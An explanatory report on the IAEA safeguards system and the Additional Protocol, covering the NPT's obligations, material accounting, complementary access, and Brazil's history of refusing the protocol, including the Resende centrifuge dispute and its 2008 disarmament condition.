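# Brazil's and Egypt's refusal of the IAEA Additional Protocol

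## The treaty's two classes of state and the inspections they accept

Brazil and Egypt let international inspectors check all the nuclear material they declare, but both refuse the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that would give the inspectors more information and wider access. Both governments argue that a state that keeps its promises should not take on new checks while other states leave their promises unmet or never made any. Brazil is referring to the five recognised nuclear powers, which have not disarmed, and Egypt mainly to Israel, which never joined the treaty.

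That treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It has 191 parties, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, a paper from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, an older body whose job the NPT greatly expanded.

### What each class promised

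Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia now holds), the United Kingdom, France and China had done so. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a weapon since. MP-IDSA notes that France and China did not join until 1992, but they still qualified as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested before the cut-off. India first tested in 1974, seven years too late. It could join today only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did before joining in 1991. Changing the date would be difficult because an amendment needs the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states.

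In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire them. The ban covers nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives, but not every military use of nuclear energy. Submarine reactors are lawful, which matters in Brazil's case.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all the material in all its peaceful nuclear work. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the IAEA makes sure that nuclear material stays in permitted use. Nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept them. The article prohibits all parties from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. It also requires safeguards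 to "avoid hampering" economic and technological development, a provision that a government wary of inspectors can cite.

The treaty offers two things in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges every party, Brazil as much as the United States, to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, although only some parties have nuclear weapons to give up.

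These promises differ considerably in precision. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins now must begin talks on its safeguards agreement by the day it deposits its accession papers, and bring the agreement into force within eighteen months. Article VI sets no date or number, and no inspector checks compliance with it. Until 1995 the states without weapons had some leverage, because the parties had to decide after 25 years whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or only for a further fixed period or periods. That year they extended it indefinitely, which in MP-IDSA's judgement secured the treaty's permanence but also "institutionalised an unequal bargain". A party may still withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but withdrawal is a drastic response to slow disarmament.

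Inspections under Article III also benefit the states that accept them, so they are not purely a concession to the nuclear-weapon states. Inspections in Brazil and Argentina reassure each country about the other, whatever the United States and Russia do with their warheads.

### How a comprehensive safeguards agreement works

The NPT leaves the detail to a separate contract between the state and the IAEA, the comprehensive safeguards agreement. These contracts follow a common template, IAEA document INFCIRC/153, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers. Egypt's has been in force since June 1982, according to the IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025). Brazil's is unusual in having four parties: Brazil, Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, the agency through which the two neighbours inspect each other. They signed this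 Quadripartite Agreement in December 1991, and it took effect in March 1994. Brazil joined the NPT in 1998, and the agreement now also meets Brazil's duty under Article III.

The state first sets up a national system of accounts and sends the IAEA an opening inventory of its nuclear material, listing the amount and location of each batch. It also provides the design of every nuclear facility, which IAEA staff check against the building. The two sides then divide the plant into areas so that they can count the material entering and leaving each one, and agree on "strategic points" where inspectors may measure, take samples or mount cameras. Inspectors were restricted to agreed points because West Germany, Japan and others with civilian nuclear industries feared for their commercial secrets when governments negotiated the template around 1970. They wanted inspectors to follow the material and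 leave the rest of the plant alone.

From then on the operator records each receipt and shipment, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA. About once a year the operator takes stock of everything the plant holds. Inspectors audit the books, weigh and measure a selection of items, and check the seals and camera recordings that cover the weeks between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals.

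At the centre of all this stands a simple sum, the material balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

A hypothetical plant makes reactor fuel from uranium enriched to 4 per cent, meaning that 4 per cent of it is the fissile isotope uranium-235. The plant starts the year with 2,000 kg of this uranium, receives 10,000 kg and ships 9,500 kg. At the end of the year, its books show 2,500 kg but the stocktaking finds 2,492 kg, so 8 kg are missing.

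A gap of that size need not mean theft or cheating, because scales are imprecise and some uranium sticks to pipes and filters. If the plant's measurements are accurate to within about 0.3 per cent of what passes through it, the expected error is around 30 kg, well above the missing 8 kg. The IAEA also compares the gap with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses. For low-enriched uranium that is 75 kg of uranium-235, or 1,875 kg of the material in this plant. The missing 8 kg contain about a third of a kilogram of uranium-235.

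Large reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, are much harder to monitor. One might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 per cent would leave an uncertainty of 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity. Accounting alone cannot rule out a diversion of that size, so the IAEA also relies on more frequent balances, cameras and a near-permanent presence. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* gives the aim as "timely detection" of a diversion, together with deterrence through the likelihood of early discovery.

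At the end of each year, the IAEA draws a conclusion about the state from the state's reports, the agency's own measurements and any other information it has. For a state with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol, the most favorable conclusion it can draw is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

### Iraq and the model protocol of 1997

Inspectors can account for every gram of declared nuclear material and still miss material in an undeclared building, because uranium that was never recorded leaves no discrepancy in the records. The designers of the system knew this, but assumed that a secret programme would eventually have to use declared material or declared plants, where inspectors would notice.

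Iraq showed how much depended on that assumption. It was a party to the NPT, and its comprehensive agreement had been in force since February 1972. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where they checked the fuel of the declared research reactors and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq than any safeguards agreement contains, including the right to visit undeclared sites. Within months they had uncovered a large effort to enrich uranium for weapons. Much of it used electromagnetic separation, a method from the American wartime bomb project that most experts had thought obsolete. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings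 close to those the inspectors regularly visited.

One can draw too much from this, because the checks on declared material in Iraq had worked about as well as their designers intended, and the failure was arguably one of intelligence and export control as much as of safeguards. But the IAEA's yearly findings covered only declared material, so they were not a good reason for Iraq's neighbours to feel safe.

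The existing agreements did allow the IAEA to ask for a "special inspection" at further places if it judged the state's information inadequate. It tried this in North Korea, where its analysis of samples in 1992 suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to see two sites that it suspected of holding waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA needed some ground for suspicion before it could ask for a special inspection, and asking for one amounted to an accusation.

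In 1993 the IAEA secretariat began a programme to find better ways of detecting undeclared nuclear work, and it separated the measures it already had legal authority to use from those it did not. Existing agreements allowed some measures, such as taking swabs for traces of uranium at places inspectors already visited, and the IAEA began introducing these in 1995. Others required the state's fresh consent, especially access to places that hold no nuclear material and information about activities that involve none. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model text for these measures, the Model Additional Protocol. Because each safeguards agreement is a contract that the Board could not rewrite on its own authority, it could only offer the model and encourage states to sign.

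It is debatable how new the resulting obligation is, and much of the later dispute depends on the answer. Article III already covers *all* nuclear material in peaceful use, so a state that hides some is in breach with or without a protocol. On that view, the protocol only lets the IAEA properly check a promise the state has already made. A government that declines to sign can answer that in Article III it agreed to a particular kind of inspection, with agreed points and limits, and that having to report more and give inspectors more access is a new duty, even if its purpose is old. Both descriptions seem to me accurate as far as they go.

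### What the other states accept

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to have safeguards agreements, but all five have signed "voluntary offer" agreements that allow the IAEA to apply safeguards at selected civilian facilities, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. The IAEA uses this right sparingly, since there is little point in checking for a secret weapons programme in a state that openly has nuclear weapons. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, lists ten selected facilities under safeguards across the five countries in 2024.

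States that never joined the NPT sign narrower, item-specific agreements. These cover only the reactors, material or equipment they list, usually because a foreign supplier insisted. Israel's has been in force since April 1975, according to the IAEA, and covers a small research reactor at Soreq that the United States supplied. It does not cover the reactor at Dimona, which outside experts generally regard as the source of the plutonium for Israel's undeclared arsenal. Pakistan accepts safeguards on power reactors that it bought abroad. India has put a list of civilian plants, but not its military ones, under safeguards, and it also has a limited Additional Protocol. The IAEA counted 144 states with Additional Protocols in force in June 2025, of which 138 had comprehensive agreements. The other six are India and the five nuclear-weapon states.

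The IAEA's findings for 2025 closely follow these differences. The table's figures come from El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the IAEA's annual statement.

| States | Agreement | What the IAEA concluded for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| 63 | Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; the search for undeclared work was unfinished |
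| 32, Brazil and Egypt among them | Comprehensive, no Additional Protocol | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| 11 | Comprehensive, with an outdated exemption for states that have little or no nuclear material | None |
| 5 nuclear-weapon states | Voluntary offer | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |
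| India, Israel, Pakistan | Item-specific | The listed items remained in peaceful activities |
| 3 parties to the NPT | None in force | None |

The rows omit one state with a comprehensive agreement, apparently Iran, which the report treats separately. The finding in the first row is the broader conclusion. Brazil and Egypt cannot get it on their present terms, and 63 states that have accepted the protocol are still waiting for it. The words "or the state withdrew it" refer to a right that Brazil and Egypt do not have. A nuclear-weapon state may take material out of safeguards and put it in a warhead without breaking its agreement.

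The two remaining countries are South Sudan and North Korea. South Sudan has not joined the NPT or concluded a safeguards agreement, and it has no significant nuclear programme. North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the treaty, announced a second in 2003, tested a weapon in 2006 and expelled the last IAEA inspectors in 2009. The other parties have never settled whether it legally left the treaty.

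## What the Additional Protocol adds, and for whom

A committee of the IAEA's Board negotiated the Additional Protocol in 1996 and 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes the main issues it faced. Under the resulting text, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)*, a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement that signs must accept every measure. Nuclear-weapon states and states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty may choose which measures to accept. Brazil and Egypt have comprehensive safeguards agreements, so they cannot sign a lighter version, such as one without visits to equipment factories.

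### The wider declarations

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement reports mainly on its nuclear material. Article 2 of the Model Additional Protocol extends reporting to much of the related industry and research, even where no uranium is present.

Under the protocol, the state reports the location, working status and estimated yearly capacity of its uranium mines and of the plants that concentrate the ore. It also reports stocks of more than ten tonnes of uranium that is not yet pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. Full safeguards accounting begins only when uranium is that pure, so under a comprehensive agreement alone the IAEA learns little about the earlier stages. With the protocol, the IAEA can compare what a country can mine with what reaches the declared plants, although it still does not audit every drum at the mines.

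The state must also describe any research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls anywhere, even if the work uses no nuclear material. A university team testing empty centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, has no nuclear material to account for, but it is learning how to enrich. Basic science and medical research are exempt. For private research without government money, the state need only make every reasonable effort to report work on a few sensitive subjects, such as enrichment and reprocessing.

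The state supplies a map of each nuclear site and describes every building on it, including the building's use and, if they are not obvious, its contents. Of the protocol's requirements, this one most directly addresses hidden work like Iraq's at Tuwaitha.

The Model Additional Protocol's first annex lists fifteen industrial activities that the state must report, including making centrifuge rotor tubes, heavy water and very pure graphite. The second lists equipment and materials whose export it must report every three months. If the IAEA asks, the importing state must confirm what it received, so the IAEA can check the exporter's report against the importer's. The state also sends the IAEA its general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years once the government has approved them, as the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive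 Safeguards Agreements* explains.

A state must submit its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and most updates by 15 May each year. Article 16 lets the Board amend the two annexes on the advice of an expert group, and the change takes effect four months later for every state with a protocol. A government already worried about growing obligations might reasonably hesitate over that clause.

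States can share the reporting with a regional body. Under the European Union's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999), governments report on research, manufacturing and exports, while the European Community reports on mines and unrefined uranium. Both provide information about buildings and waste. This division is somewhat relevant to Brazil and Argentina, which already have a joint inspectorate, ABACC.

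### Short-notice visits and their limits

Complementary access is the IAEA's right to visit a location and inspect it, and the conditions for using it depend on the location. Inspectors may ask to see any building on a nuclear site without a suspicion or discrepancy to justify the visit, and the same applies to mines and stores of unrefined uranium. At a research laboratory or equipment factory outside a nuclear site, the IAEA must first have a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency to resolve. It normally has to let the state explain before it asks to visit.

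The IAEA can also request access to any other location in the country, but at first only to take environmental samples. If the samples do not resolve the IAEA's question, inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors. A state that cannot provide access to such a location must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring location or by other means. The protocol therefore gives inspectors much less power than they had in Iraq after the Gulf War.

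The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice of a visit. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site and want to see another building there, the notice falls to two hours, or less in exceptional cases. The IAEA must give its reasons in writing, and visits take place in working hours. Officials of the state may accompany the inspectors as long as they do not delay them.

Article 4 forbids the IAEA to check the declarations mechanically or systematically, and the agency has used complementary access sparingly. In 2018, 183 of its 3,011 verifications in the field were complementary accesses, up from 140 the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. That is about 6 per cent, and fewer than two visits for the average state with a protocol.

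Environmental sampling works because nuclear work is hard to do without leaving traces. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory examines particles too small to see. The mix of uranium isotopes in a single particle can show whether someone has enriched uranium, and to what level. The IAEA was already taking such samples at places it inspected, and the protocol lets it take them elsewhere. Article 9 also provides for sampling air, water or soil across a wide area, but the IAEA needs the Board's approval to use this method, and the Board has not yet given it.

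A state can ask for managed access under Article 7 to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or security rules, or to keep weapons-related knowledge from spreading. The state might cover a machine, switch off computer screens or keep inspectors to an agreed route. These arrangements must not prevent the inspectors from establishing that there is no undeclared nuclear work at the site. How much inspectors need to see is open to argument, and Brazil and the IAEA disagreed about it at the Resende enrichment plant under Brazil's existing agreement.

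### How the IAEA reaches the broader conclusion

For each state, a group of IAEA staff compares the state's declarations with inspection results, trade data, satellite images and published research. If a state reports no work on centrifuges but its engineers publish papers on rotor bearings, the group will want an explanation.

The group also works out the routes by which that state could obtain enough material for a bomb. One route might be to remove low-enriched uranium from a declared plant and enrich it further in a secret one. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how staff estimate how long each route would take and sort the routes into those of up to two years, two to five years, and five or more. The IAEA gives the most attention to short routes and those involving the most sensitive material. It relies especially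 on complementary access and analysis at headquarters to detect steps at undeclared places. Brazil was one of thirteen states whose experts helped the IAEA estimate how quickly a state could process material in a secret plant.

To draw the broader conclusion, the IAEA must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. These findings are only as reliable as the search behind them, and the search takes years. Morocco's protocol took effect in April 2011, but the IAEA first drew the broader conclusion for it for 2024. Lesotho's took effect in April 2010, and the country first received the conclusion for 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The United Arab Emirates' protocol dates from December 2010, and *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) counts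 the latest finding as the country's fourth.

A state can also lose the conclusion through no fault of its own. For 2025, the IAEA again could not draw it for Ukraine, because the war keeps inspectors from some of the material Ukraine declared. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) adds that the inspectors found nothing to suggest a proliferation concern there.

Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it can combine its old and new powers in what it calls integrated safeguards. It may replace some routine inspections with fewer, less predictable ones, because it has better grounds for thinking that no secret plant exists to process diverted material. The protocol therefore adds to a state's obligations, but it can reduce the burden of routine inspections after the wait for the broader conclusion.

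The IAEA also looks for undeclared work in states without a protocol, including Brazil and Egypt. It bought more than 2,800 satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua, and needs no state's permission to do so. But if an image shows an unfamiliar building, inspectors have no ordinary right to visit it. They can question the government, visit if invited, or take the drastic step of a special inspection. The IAEA therefore limits its yearly finding for these states to declared material. The omission of undeclared material does not imply that a state is hiding something.

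### A centrifuge plant and its workshop

The difference is clearest in a hypothetical state that runs a centrifuge plant and makes the centrifuges in a workshop 200 km away.

Even without a protocol, inspectors know a great deal about the plant. They have its design, and they weigh the cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, as they enter and leave and measure how enriched the contents are. They also install cameras, apply seals and wipe surfaces to collect particles. They can usually enter the centrifuge hall at short notice a limited number of times a year to look for changes in the pipework that would let the operator make the highly enriched uranium used in bombs. The countries with centrifuge technology worked out this approach with inspectors in the early 1980s.

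With a protocol, inspectors can do all this and also ask about the rest of the site. An inspector checking cylinders can ask to enter a storage building across the road and expect to be inside two hours later. Without a protocol, the inspector could enter that building only if it was part of the declared facility or the state chose to open it.

The protocol makes the most difference for the workshop. Because the workshop holds no uranium, a state without a protocol doesn't have to report it, and inspectors have no routine right to visit. The protocol requires the state to report the workshop's location and output every year.

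Suppose that the workshop has reported making about 10,000 rotor tubes over five years, enough for 10,000 centrifuges. Inspectors know that the plant runs 8,000 machines. The state explains that 700 tubes failed their tests and 300 are in a store, which still leaves 1,000 to account for:

10,000 made − 8,000 installed − 700 rejected − 300 in store = 1,000 unexplained

If each machine had a capacity of 5 separative work units (the industry's measure of enrichment effort) a year, 1,000 machines could provide 5,000. Starting from natural uranium, they would need a little over a year to produce highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, which the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. The gap may well have an ordinary explanation, such as machines that broke and were scrapped. But it gives the IAEA something specific to ask about and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, grounds to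 visit the workshop on 24 hours' notice.

At the workshop, inspectors could look around, take samples and examine production and shipping records. The state could cover the rotors to hide their dimensions and material, because inspectors only need to count them for this purpose. If the workshop were on the plant's own site, inspectors could ask to see it even without a discrepancy.

Much of this depends on the state declaring the workshop. Cotton swipes would pick up no uranium particles in a secret workshop that had never handled uranium. To find it, the IAEA would need a lead from purchases, satellite images or another government's intelligence. The protocol doesn't generate such leads, but it makes them far more useful.

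### What four kinds of state owe

The table compares the duties. For the nuclear-weapon states it takes the United States, whose protocol is the broadest of the five.

| | Non-nuclear-weapon state with a protocol | Non-nuclear-weapon state without one | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material under safeguards | All in peaceful use | All in peaceful use | At facilities the IAEA selects from a national list | At listed civilian facilities |
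| Research without nuclear material | Declares | No duty | Declares, with a national-security exclusion | No duty |
| Manufacture of centrifuges and other listed equipment | Declares | No duty | Declares, with the same exclusion | No duty |
| Exports of listed equipment | Reports every three months | No duty under its safeguards agreement | Reports, with the same exclusion | Reports |
| Complementary access | Yes | No | Yes, with the same exclusion | No |

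The US Additional Protocol is almost identical to the model text, except that a few lines in Article 1 let the United States exclude the IAEA from activities of direct national-security significance and from related places and information. The United States itself decides what qualifies. Non-nuclear-weapon states may not exclude anything on that ground, although they may ask for managed access.

The United States had no obligation to accept an Additional Protocol, according to a U.S. Senate report. It did so more to influence other countries than to have its own plants inspected. President George W. Bush told the Senate that acceptance would strengthen the American case for universal adoption, and a source quoted in Hirsch (2004) considers the American position a significant factor in many non-nuclear-weapon states' early decisions to sign. If so, governments cared about unequal burdens when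 the protocol was new, and a largely symbolic concession partly satisfied them. The United States was slow to deliver that concession. It signed in June 1998, the U.S. State Department's analysis for the Senate, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), followed nearly four years later, and the protocol took effect only in January 2009.

Slovenia's protocol, which the legal database Tax-Fin-Lex reproduces, follows the model and covers government-backed fuel-cycle research carried out anywhere. Britain's earlier protocol was narrower. The government agreed to report such research only if it was for, in co-operation with or otherwise relevant to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it limited its reports on manufacturing in a similar way. These limits make sense if the purpose is to catch secret programmes in other countries, since British help to one of them would be a useful clue. But they also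 mean that Britain gave up little compared with Slovenia.

India accepts even less, and its commitment is much smaller than that of most other states diplomats list as having an Additional Protocol. Its agreement with the IAEA builds on older rules for safeguarding individual items, which aimed to keep nuclear assistance from serving a military purpose. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints those rules. India's protocol adds reports on exports and some practical help for inspectors, such as longer visas. It does not provide for complementary access or require declarations about research or mines. India agreed to the protocol on the understanding that it would not interfere with activities outside safeguards, including the weapons programme.

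### Who has joined, and what it costs

Guinea and Somalia each brought a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol into force in 2026, according to a European Union statement that June. That leaves Equatorial Guinea as the only NPT party without a comprehensive agreement. If nothing else has changed since the IAEA's June 2025 count, 146 states now have protocols, 140 of them with comprehensive agreements. Another 47 states had safeguards agreements but no protocol in June 2025.

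The number of states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force has grown slowly for some time, from 136 in 2023 to 137 in 2024 and 138 in 2025. The number with the broader conclusion rose from 74 to 75 in 2024 and did not change in 2025. Most states without a protocol have little or no nuclear industry, so Brazil and Egypt are more unusual than the totals alone show.

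The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists twelve states that had signed protocols but not brought them into force by the end of that year, among them Algeria, Malaysia and Iran. Iran applied its protocol provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, which shows how easily a state can withdraw access it has never made binding. Brazil and Egypt are not on the list, and neither are Argentina, Saudi Arabia or Syria. The Board had not approved a protocol text for any of the five.

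Some states have made the protocol compulsory for themselves through other treaties. The five Central Asian republics must have one under their regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty, and they may not export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state that lacks one, according to the IAEA. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, instead preserves existing commitments. A member without nuclear weapons that had an Additional Protocol in force when the treaty took effect in January 2021 must keep it or an equivalent, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor.

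Governments have published little about what compliance costs them, so claims that the burden is heavy or trivial are hard to test. A state needs laws that oblige private companies to report, officials to collect and check the returns, and people ready to receive inspectors at a day's notice. Visual Compliance's *Proposed Information Collection; Comment Request; Additional Protocol Report Forms* describes the forms that companies in the United States fill in, which cover mining, buildings on selected sites, equipment manufacture, trade and research. A country with one research reactor would have much less to report than one that mines and enriches uranium and builds centrifuges.

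Inspections probably make up less of the Additional Protocol's burden than its name suggests. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied its latest planning method to 45 states with the broader conclusion, and in almost all of them the expected number of visits each year stayed the same or fell. For Brazil, which makes its own centrifuges, the risk of exposing a design may matter more, though it wouldn't appear in a budget.

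## Brazil's refusal

Brazil's objections to the NPT predate the Additional Protocol by some thirty years. In the mid-1960s Brazil was one of eight countries from outside the two Cold War alliances on the Geneva committee that discussed the draft treaty. The eight wanted the nuclear powers to accept firmer disarmament duties in return for other countries giving up nuclear weapons. Brazil also objected that the draft permanently divided the world into two classes of state, and that it would have barred Brazil from developing nuclear explosives for civil engineering, which some people then expected to be useful for digging canals (Duarte, 2017, *The role of Brazil in multilateral disarmament efforts*). The United States and the Soviet Union, which co-chaired the committee, rejected several amendments and sent their text to the UN General Assembly without the committee's agreement. Sérgio Duarte,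 a Brazilian ambassador who presided over the 2005 NPT Review Conference, gives Brazil's side of the story. Brazil's complaint about two classes of state has hardly changed since the 1960s.

### Joining in 1998

Brazil stayed outside the treaty and built up a nuclear industry. It bought a power reactor from the American company Westinghouse, and in the mid-1970s it ordered eight more from West Germany, along with help in enriching uranium. American opposition and a shortage of money slowed the German deal, and the armed forces started their own "parallel" programme, which included enrichment and a reactor for submarines. In 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil had developed its own centrifuges. In 1990 his successor, Fernando Collor, announced that Brazil would not pursue research into nuclear explosives.

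Brazil finally joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty for both principled and practical reasons. It faced no threat that a bomb could counter. Argentina had joined in 1995, and by 1998 the only other states outside the treaty were, by Duarte's count, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea (though North Korea was still formally a party). Brazil did not want to be grouped with them. Staying out prolonged old suspicions and made it harder to buy industrial materials from abroad. Officials also concluded that Brazil could more effectively press the nuclear powers to disarm as a member than from outside.

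Congress approved Brazil's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Legislative Decree 65 of 2 July 1998, on the understanding that, in accordance with Article VI, "effective measures" would follow to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and to eliminate nuclear weapons totally. This goes further than Article VI, which requires only negotiations. But Congress set no deadline and did not make any of Brazil's own duties depend on the outcome. The understanding recorded why Brazil had agreed, and later governments could cite it. It did not mention inspections, although the IAEA had approved the Model Additional Protocol fourteen months earlier.

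That June, Brazil had also helped to found the New Agenda Coalition, along with Egypt and other states that press for disarmament together.

### The covered centrifuges at Resende

Brazil's first serious dispute with the inspectors arose under its existing agreement. Brazil was preparing to open a plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, to enrich uranium for its power reactors with centrifuges designed by the navy. In early 2004, IAEA inspectors found parts of the site and its equipment hidden from view. Brazilian officials openly admitted this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*. They said the machines were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier ones and that a competitor who saw them could copy them. Brazil was willing to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant and take samples in the surrounding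 area.

Such tests can confirm that the declared product is low-enriched, but not that inspectors have seen all the uranium. A centrifuge plant consists of cascades, groups of machines joined by pipes so that each stage enriches the gas a little further. An operator could add a hidden connection, feed in unrecorded uranium and draw off the product where nobody was measuring. The operator could also join several cascades end to end, so that each further enriches the product of the one before. Enriching natural uranium to 4 per cent takes roughly three quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, a level suitable for bombs. Inspectors therefore need to see the pipework, but Brazil had hidden some of the equipment at Resende.

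Hardly anyone involved thought that Brazil was making a bomb. IAEA officials and foreign diplomats were annoyed because Brazil was setting an awkward precedent while they were trying to get Iran and North Korea to accept similar inspections. Remarks by Brazilian politicians had made matters worse. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who became president in 2003, had called the NPT discriminatory during his campaign, and his science minister, Roberto Amaral, had said that Brazil should keep up its knowledge in every field, including how to make nuclear weapons. Lula distanced himself from Amaral's remark, and Amaral soon left the government. Brazilian diplomats resented President George W. Bush's February 2004 proposal to stop any more countries from acquiring enrichment technology. The American government nevertheless treated the Resende affair gently. Roger Noriega, the State Department official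 responsible for Latin America, said that he had confidence in Brazil and that the matter was for the IAEA to handle.

Brazil and the IAEA settled in late 2004. Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see more of the pipes, valves and connections around them, and the IAEA accepted that it could do its job with this access. The compromise was possible because Brazil wanted to hide the rotor and bearings, which determine a centrifuge's efficiency, while inspectors were looking for signs of misuse, which would appear mainly in the plumbing. The plant started operating in 2006.

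The Resende dispute is weaker evidence about the Additional Protocol than it may seem, because it concerned a declared plant, and the protocol would still have let Brazil request managed access and cover the same machines. The dispute did show how much trouble Brazil was willing to accept over a routine inspection to protect the machines' design.

### Ambassador Abdenur's answer

Meanwhile, the United States and others were urging Brazil to sign the protocol. Roberto Abdenur had just become ambassador in Washington after two years as Brazil's representative to the IAEA. He set out his government's position at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars on 14 May 2004. According to him, Brazil had never said it would not sign and was studying the text carefully. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections* quotes him as calling the protocol "good, but not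 a one-size-fits-all agreement." He objected to the United States' aim of making it a universal standard.

Abdenur also asked other governments to recognise that Brazil was in a "special situation", as a country that had given up a nuclear weapons programme. It is unclear what this recognition would have meant in practice. The IAEA could perhaps have offered arrangements for particular sites, but not a lighter version of the protocol, for which Brazil was not eligible.

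According to the Wilson Center's *Brazil's Ambassador Discusses Nonproliferation* (2004), the ambassador said that Brazil accepted safeguards at Resende and was arguing only about how to apply them. He also complained that the Bush administration's Nuclear Posture Review, which stressed the continuing usefulness of nuclear weapons, eroded the Article VI commitment to disarmament. Brazil was already arguing in 2004 that the burdens were unequal, but this was one argument among several, and Brazil did not make it a condition.

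### The condition of December 2008

Brazil's National Defence Strategy, which Lula issued as Decree 6703 on 18 December 2008, made progress on nuclear disarmament a condition for accepting further restrictions under the NPT. In the English version that Duarte quotes, Brazil will not subscribe to "any additions" to the NPT "intended to broaden restrictions established by the Treaty" unless the nuclear powers have "made any progress on the central premise of the Treaty", which is their own nuclear disarmament. Nelson Jobim, the defence minister, and Roberto Mangabeira Unger, the minister for strategic affairs, led the drafting. The strategy also listed nuclear technology, space and cyber as the three fields in which the country needed autonomy.

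The passage does not name the Additional Protocol, which is strictly an addition to a state's safeguards agreement and not to the NPT. A government that wanted to sign could therefore have argued that the condition did not apply. Brazil ruled out that interpretation in its *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a report to that year's Review Conference. In paragraph 24, Brazil cites the 2008 decree and explains that it will accept safeguards beyond those the NPT prescribes "only after the nuclear-weapon States have advanced in the Treaty's main objective". In the same paragraph, it describes the protocol as a voluntary commitment and presents the condition as prompted by Brazil's "impeccable track record".

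It is less clear how much progress would be enough. Read literally, "any progress" requires very little. The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, but Brazil evidently did not think that this met the condition. Elsewhere in the 2015 report, Brazil calls on the nuclear-weapon states to commit to a time frame for eliminating their arsenals completely. This is a much greater demand, though Brazil does not present it as a condition for signing. Neither document gives a number of warheads or a date, or names anyone other than Brazil who could decide that the nuclear powers had done enough.

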